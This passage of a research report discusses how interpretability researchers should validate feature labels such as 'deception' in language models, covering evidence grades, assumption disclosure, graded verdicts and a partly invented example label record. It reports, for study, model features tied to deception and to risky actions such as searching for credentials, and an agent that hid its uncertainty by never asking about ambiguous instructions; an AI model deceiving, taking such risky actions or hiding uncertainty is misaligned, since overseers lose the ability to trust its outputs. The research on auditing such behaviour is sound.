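Interpretability has no standard manual of categories like psychiatry's DSM. A researcher can label a feature "deception" and publish the label without supporting evidence, because the field has not agreed on what evidence to require. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey matches each kind of claim about a feature to the tests it needs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to disclose the assumptions behind them. The website Mechanistic Validity (2026) sets out a framework for judging claims about the insides of neural networks, with graded verdicts instead of scores.

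| Proposal | What the researcher would add to "deception" |
|---|---|
| Separate descriptions | One description of the texts that activate the feature and another of what it makes the model produce |
| Matching tests to claims | The kind of claim the label makes, and the results of the tests for that kind |
| Disclosing assumptions | For a causal claim, what must be true for the experiment to support it |
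| Graded verdicts | How strong the evidence is and what nobody has tested |

### Separate descriptions of inputs and outputs

The easiest of these rules to follow is to write two descriptions of each feature, one for its input and one for its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues take this distinction from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025). The input description is a content label, and the output description covers what the feature contributes to the text the model writes, like the interpretations that Liu and colleagues' raters judged.

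An output description is usually narrower than a role label, because a list of the words a feature promotes doesn't show whether the feature makes a model lie over a whole conversation.

A form with one blank for the texts that activate a feature and another for the feature's effects on the model's behaviour would stop readers from mistaking a description of the texts for a description of the behaviour. If the second blank is empty, readers can see that nobody has tested the feature's effects. The form would not ensure that either description is correct.

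### Matching tests to claims

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim. Here are their grades, applied to a "deception" feature.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is active on text about deception | Selected passages that activate it | Correct predictions on unseen passages | Near misses, counterexamples and comparison with similar features |
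| It predicts when the model will deceive | A correlation in the data used to find it | Success on new data, compared with a baseline | Tests in other settings, and checks for confounding and leaked answers |
| The model uses it to deceive | Activity during deception, or steering without controls | A targeted change with the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative routes |
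| Researchers can use it to prevent deception | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with a check for side effects | Comparison with equally well-tuned methods, and tests of whether the effect lasts |

The grades stop evidence for one claim from passing as evidence for another. A detection score, for example, bears only on the first.

Reconstruction error can make a feature look more important than it is. To switch off a feature, a researcher may replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, leaving that feature out. This also removes everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which was up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model may then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the feature. A safer method changes only the feature:

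new activation = original activation + (new strength − old strength) × d

where d is the feature's direction. If the strength stays the same, so does the activation.

Alternative routes are harder to rule out. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which a model's activation consists of three numbers and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is 0 for both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference between the outputs.

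Now a researcher copies one direction, an equal mix of the first and second numbers, from A to B. B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The output rises because the copying moves a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into a number that the model doesn't normally use for these inputs. The third number, which normally carries the answer, never changes, so the experiment wrongly suggests that the copied direction carries it.

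This is why Lamsiyah and colleagues count a successful intervention as only moderate evidence of a role. Applying their grades still takes a good deal of judgement, and two reviewers could disagree about, for example, how close a near miss must be.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu object that researchers often report how well an experiment worked but omit the assumptions that connect the result to their conclusion. If turning up a feature changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the feature's direction can affect that behaviour. It does not test whether the model divides its activity as the dictionary does, or whether the feature would break down into simpler ones.

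Under their rule, a researcher who writes that a deception feature makes a model lie would have to:

1. state in the abstract that the claim is causal;
2. name the method that supports it, such as steering;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or state what finding would count against it;
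5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

One assumption might be that a false answer is a lie and not a mistake. The researcher could test this by steering the model in the same way on questions that give it no reason to lie. If false answers were just as common there, the researcher could claim only that the feature makes the model less accurate. Berg and colleagues' TruthfulQA results are open to the same doubt.

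Lin and Liu also list completeness, the assumption that the dictionary contains every relevant feature. Auditors rely on this assumption whenever they take inactive deception features as a good sign.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that they can avoid the rule by describing their findings without causal language. This leaves a large gap, because feature labels rarely contain causal words. The label "deception" isn't worded as a causal claim, but an auditor who suppresses the feature to make a model honest is treating it as one. The rule should therefore cover how people use a label as well as how they word it.

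Another objection is that the field is too young for formal disclosure. Lin and Liu reply, convincingly, that they are asking authors to disclose only assumptions their experiments already depend on. They take more seriously the worry that authors will paste in boilerplate, and want reviewers to reject it. Requirement 4 should help, because a finding that would count against one particular claim is hard to copy from another paper.

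### Two coders and 30 papers

Lin and Liu audited the field to show that researchers rarely disclose their assumptions, but their coders had trouble agreeing. One person first coded ten hand-picked papers and found no section on assumptions in any of them. Two people then independently coded 30 papers using their titles, abstracts and publication details.

| What they coded | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
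|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Whether the paper discloses assumptions | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Whether it tests if the claim could be false | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Whether it offers validation scores in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On disclosure, neither coder found a dedicated section in any paper, so they rated every paper "partial" or "none". They agreed on 17 papers and disagreed on 13. A kappa of 0.26 is possible only if the same coder chose "partial" in all 13 disagreements. Like Liu and colleagues' raters, the coders seem to have drawn the boundary between two labels in different places.

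Lin and Liu report that the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as disclosure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is a hard case. The coder of the first ten papers recorded no statement of assumptions in it, but the paper acknowledges that there was no ground truth for checking a dictionary. Another coder could reasonably have called that partial disclosure.

Lin and Liu think the coders' disagreement strengthens their case, since clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. But a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement. They could tell the two explanations apart by adding examples of what counts to the rule and having new coders apply it to the same abstracts.

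Of the 30 papers, 19 offer validation scores in place of assumptions if each disagreement is settled with the more lenient code, and 26 do if it is settled with the harsher one. Even that range may be too narrow, because another coder who rated the same papers agreed with the lenient set of codes at a kappa of only 0.25 and chose the middle category much more often.

All the coders agreed that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result. But abstracts don't show what sections a paper contains, so two people who read only abstracts would probably have agreed on zero however many such sections existed. The single coder who searched the main text of ten papers provides better evidence, even without a second coder for comparison. Lin and Liu say their argument doesn't depend on how common the fault is, and their case for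 disclosure holds even though the counts are weak.

### Verdicts instead of scores

Mechanistic Validity divides doubts about a claim into five kinds in *The Five Validity Types*. The table applies the questions given there to a "deception" feature.

| Kind of validity | Question | A relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the concept clear enough to test? | Is the feature inactive on sarcasm and fiction? |
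| Measurement | Can we trust the instrument? | Does a new training run produce the same feature? |
| Internal | Does the feature cause the behaviour? | Does switching it off reduce deception more than switching off random features? |
| External | Does the result hold elsewhere? | Is the effect similar on other prompts? |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the wording? | Would "formal language with negation" fit as well? |

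Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rule out a single overall score, because it can hide a serious weakness. A claim that scores 0.9 on four kinds of validity and 0.2 on the fifth averages 0.76, the same as a claim that scores 0.76 on all five. Under the framework, the weakest kind of validity limits the verdict, so strong steering results can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page defines five grades:

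- **Proposed:** someone has stated a testable claim and measured something relevant to it.
- **Causally suggestive:** removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one of the same size.
- **Mechanistically supported:** the component is also enough to produce the behaviour, and the effect is selective and repeatable.
- **Triangulated:** methods that rest on different assumptions point to the same mechanism.
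- **Validated:** the account is complete within a stated scope, and someone has confirmed a new numerical prediction from it.

Two further verdicts cover claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it can't separate from a rival explanation.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires every partial verdict to name what nobody has tested. An invented example is "Feature 4,211 contributes to false statements by Llama 3.3 70B in one hidden-role game. Causally suggestive; external and interpretive validity unaddressed." DSM-III put its warnings in an introduction that many users probably never read. A warning in each verdict is harder to miss, although people can still quote the grade and leave out the rest.

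Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* requires a reliability of 0.7 for the middle grade. Detection scores fell far short of that when van der Ben and colleagues repeated them on fresh samples.

The framework also has a reliability problem. *Verdicts* ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported" and gives a small network that does modular addition as an example of a validated claim. *The Five Validity Types* reverses that order and states that no published paper has yet reached "validated". Two careful assessors who had read different pages could therefore give the same claim different verdicts. The definitions do not include a figure for how often assessors agree.

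The verdicts might also have missed the opposed effects of the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Turning the feature down made the model search less for credentials, but so did amplifying it strongly. A researcher who only turned it down, and compared the result with the effect of random directions, could still have graded the claim "the feature contributes to risky actions" as "causally suggestive". The framework lists graded response (how an effect changes with the strength of the intervention) among its criteria, but none of the first four grades specifically requires it.

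### The verdict on autoencoder features

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse autoencoder features places them between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". The strongest features, which reappear in new training runs and respond to steering, approach "causally suggestive", but most remain "proposed". The main open questions are whether a different method or another training run would find the same features, and whether another label would fit equally well.

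The case study's conclusion seems about right for a typical feature that someone has labelled "deception", but parts of its reasoning are too harsh. It calls the usual evidence for a label circular, because researchers write the label from the same texts they then cite as evidence for it. This is true if nobody tests the label on anything else, but detection scores come from passages that the labelling model has not seen, so a label can fail.

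The case study also goes too far in treating disagreement between training runs as proof that a result can't be valid. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, the learned features closely matched the true ones even though separate runs agreed less well. Spitzer and Fleiss overstated the link between reliability and validity in much the same way.

### Standardising the wording now

People who want a common vocabulary argue that findings can't accumulate without one. In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jihoon Jeong argues that unless reports on different models share the same structure, terminology and standards of evidence, they will remain anecdotes that nobody can compare. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that researchers' inconsistent use of key terms makes methods hard to compare, so they give mathematical definitions of qualities used to judge explanations,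 such as simplicity.

Standard feature labels would replace Neuronpedia's three wordings for plural nouns with one, and auditors could count the features in a class without first deciding which labels mean the same thing.

A precise rule can make raters agree on a wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether four language models could tell which rules an automated checker for AI agents is able to verify. The models agreed almost unanimously on clear material, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. On rules for agents, agreement partly recovered, but the models now overclaimed together, judging the same rules verifiable when they were not, and the precision of their unanimous verdicts dropped from 97–99 per cent to 83 per cent. The paper compares the effect of its highly specific scoring rule with what happened in psychiatry.

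A shared list of labels could also lead raters to agree on the wrong label. If the list included "deception" but not "text about deception", raters would agree on "deception" even when the missing label was the accurate one. It would be safer to standardise what information a label must include first, and choose the wording once researchers know which distinctions matter.

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts medical case reports and diagnosis to classify faults in the behaviour of AI models. It gives each case a report in 13 sections, assesses it on four axes modelled on those of DSM-III, and assigns it to one or more of five categories. It sorts cases by presumed cause rather than by symptom, so two models that both make up facts would get different diagnoses if one had learned from faulty data and the other had been instructed to answer every question.

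One diagnosis, "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", comes from an AI agent that reported on its own work over 30 days. It counted 76 ambiguous instructions and had asked about none of them. The agent also gave the explanation, which was that training had discouraged it from showing uncertainty.

M-CARE offers almost no evidence of reliability. One research group documented all 20 cases, eight of them from the same agent, so nobody knows whether another group would reach the same diagnoses. Jeong acknowledges this and also acknowledges that four of the syndromes may be aspects of a single agent's behaviour. The top level of M-CARE's scale of evidence requires independent replication, and no case has reached that level. In the first case, Jeong diagnosed a disorder in the model Mistral 7B, then reclassified it as a trait after recognising that the data came from a stress test.

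M-CARE's one controlled experiment is more solid. Claude Haiku cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds of a trust game by default, but in only about 20 per cent when given competitive instructions. Jeong then uses an index to compare the effect of instructions across five games, but this measurement is doubtful. The raw changes in Avalon, Codenames and chess were almost equal, at 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24. After rescaling, they became 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, so the ranking of these three games comes from the rescaling.

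Jeong presents the classification as a working hypothesis and invites others to test it. A good start would be for several groups to diagnose the same transcripts and compare their results. Researchers could then test, in the spirit of Robins and Guze, whether a diagnosis predicts which remedy works.

### Holding role labels back

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In their example, a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers temporarily silence a brain region, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs regions further along, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers switch off a component.

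Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component supposedly performs, then working out predictions that rival accounts don't share. Three accounts of the "unsafe and risky code" feature make different predictions about amplification:

- If the feature urges the model to take risks, risky actions should keep increasing as it gets stronger.
- If it only warns the model, risky actions should keep decreasing.
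- If it represents both a forbidden action and disapproval of it, as Anthropic suggests, risky actions may first increase and then decrease.

One experiment at one strength can't separate these accounts. Hu and colleagues don't propose a rule for labels, but their argument supports leaving the role blank until someone has tested the rival explanations. They also warn against treating their principles as a fixed checklist. A checklist such as van der Ben and colleagues' can make scores easier to interpret, but no general list can cover in advance the rival explanations for a particular feature.

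Nobody could run such experiments on 34 million features, but an auditor needs role labels only for the few features that support a finding. Until those features are tested, their labels can report the observed effect without explaining its cause, for example "strong amplification led to refusals in one coding task".

### Labels as disposable hints

A third group cares less about whether labels are correct than about whether they lead to new findings. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that sparse autoencoders are good for finding concepts nobody thought to look for but poor for acting on concepts already chosen.

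Two large evaluations compared autoencoder features with simpler methods. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that autoencoder features added nothing to what they could predict from the raw activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, simple methods detected concepts better than autoencoder features, and prompting a model changed its output more successfully than steering with features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result for making a model answer in a chosen language. Directions built from raw activations scored 84.5 and those built from autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

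Autoencoders did better when researchers had no concept in mind. In one project, they helped researchers find which qualities of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. After naming a quality, researchers can test it on new headlines without the autoencoder, so a bad label would only lead to a failed test.

Peng and colleagues' distinction implies that auditors should use a probe to look for "deception", since they choose that concept in advance, and use autoencoders to find concepts they did not anticipate. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview mostly started from concepts chosen in advance.

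The online essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes a related view to the researcher Neel Nanda, who would judge progress by results on real models even when understanding is partial. It contrasts this with Leo Gao's long-term bet on complete explanations, which Gao expects to hold up better as models change.

Treating labels as hints makes sense when somebody checks every lead. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, labeling a dictionary of 34 million features would cost only about $6,800. But judging a tool by its successes can't reveal what it missed. If an auditor finds nothing because the relevant feature was mislabeled, there is no failed lead to show that the label was wrong.

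*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a test that would help, which is to search for cases where the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive and cases where the mechanism is active without the behaviour. For a "deception" feature, this means finding known lies on which it is inactive and honest answers on which it is active. The essay's larger aim is a formal proof that no exceptions exist within a limited domain. That seems out of reach for deception, because nobody can yet define it formally.

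### A record for one label

The record below, written for this report, illustrates how a label could include its evidence. It describes the "unsafe and risky code" feature of Claude Mythos Preview. The steering results come from Anthropic's experiments, but the exclusions, strengths, identifiers and agreement figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Active on code or commands that could expose secrets, destroy data or get round a permission check |
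| Exclusions | Inactive on harmless bugs and on safe code that deals with security, such as a password checker |
| Tested effect and strength range | In one task with missing credentials, from −1 to 4 times maximum strength: turned down, the model searched less because it never considered the risky approach; strongly amplified, it searched less because it often refused. In some other tasks, moderate amplification of such features increased misbehaviour. No comparison with random directions. |
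| Model and dictionary | Training snapshot 12, dictionary version 3, feature 88,104 |
| Rater agreement on fresh samples | Two raters wrote labels from different passages. Readers who applied the two labels to 120 new passages, half of them active, gave the same answer for 103 (kappa 0.72, 95 per cent interval 0.59 to 0.84) |
| Rival labels | "Forbidden action and disapproval of it"; "vocabulary of computer security" |
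| Expiry | Lapses after any further training of the model, or if a new sample brings kappa below 0.6. The tested effect does not extend to other kinds of task. |

Each field guards against a known failure and leaves others open.

| Field | Guards against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Mistaking the subject of the texts for the model's behaviour | Relevant texts on which the feature is inactive |
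| Exclusions | A label so broad that it fits many other features | Confusions that nobody thought to test |
| Tested effect and strength range | Assuming that an "unsafe" feature makes the model less safe | The feature's role at normal strength, and routes that only steering opens |
| Model and dictionary | Applying an early label to a later model, or mixing up features with the same label | Whether another dictionary would contain the feature |
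| Rater agreement | A label that reflects one unusual sample | Errors that the raters share |
| Rival labels | Treating the first plausible label as established | Explanations that nobody has suggested |
| Expiry | A label that outlives its evidence | People who go on using it anyway |

The strength range has to come from tests on the feature itself. In Mechanistic Validity's case study, output typically becomes incoherent at ten or more times a feature's usual strength. Yet Claude 3 Sonnet could still answer that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers set its Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the feature's maximum.

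Half of the 120 passages activate the feature, which makes kappa fairly precise, but unsafe code is rare in ordinary text, so an auditor would see many more false alarms than kappa suggests. The entry also shows only that the two labels pick out much the same passages. Both raters might have written "vocabulary of computer security" and agreed just as well, so the rival labels need their own test, such as code that deletes a user's files without using any security terms.

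The record lists events after which researchers should stop relying on a label, rather than an expiry date, because a label can become wrong as soon as training resumes or stay right for years if the model doesn't change. Psychiatry had no such rule for its criteria, and the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia hindered research into new drugs.
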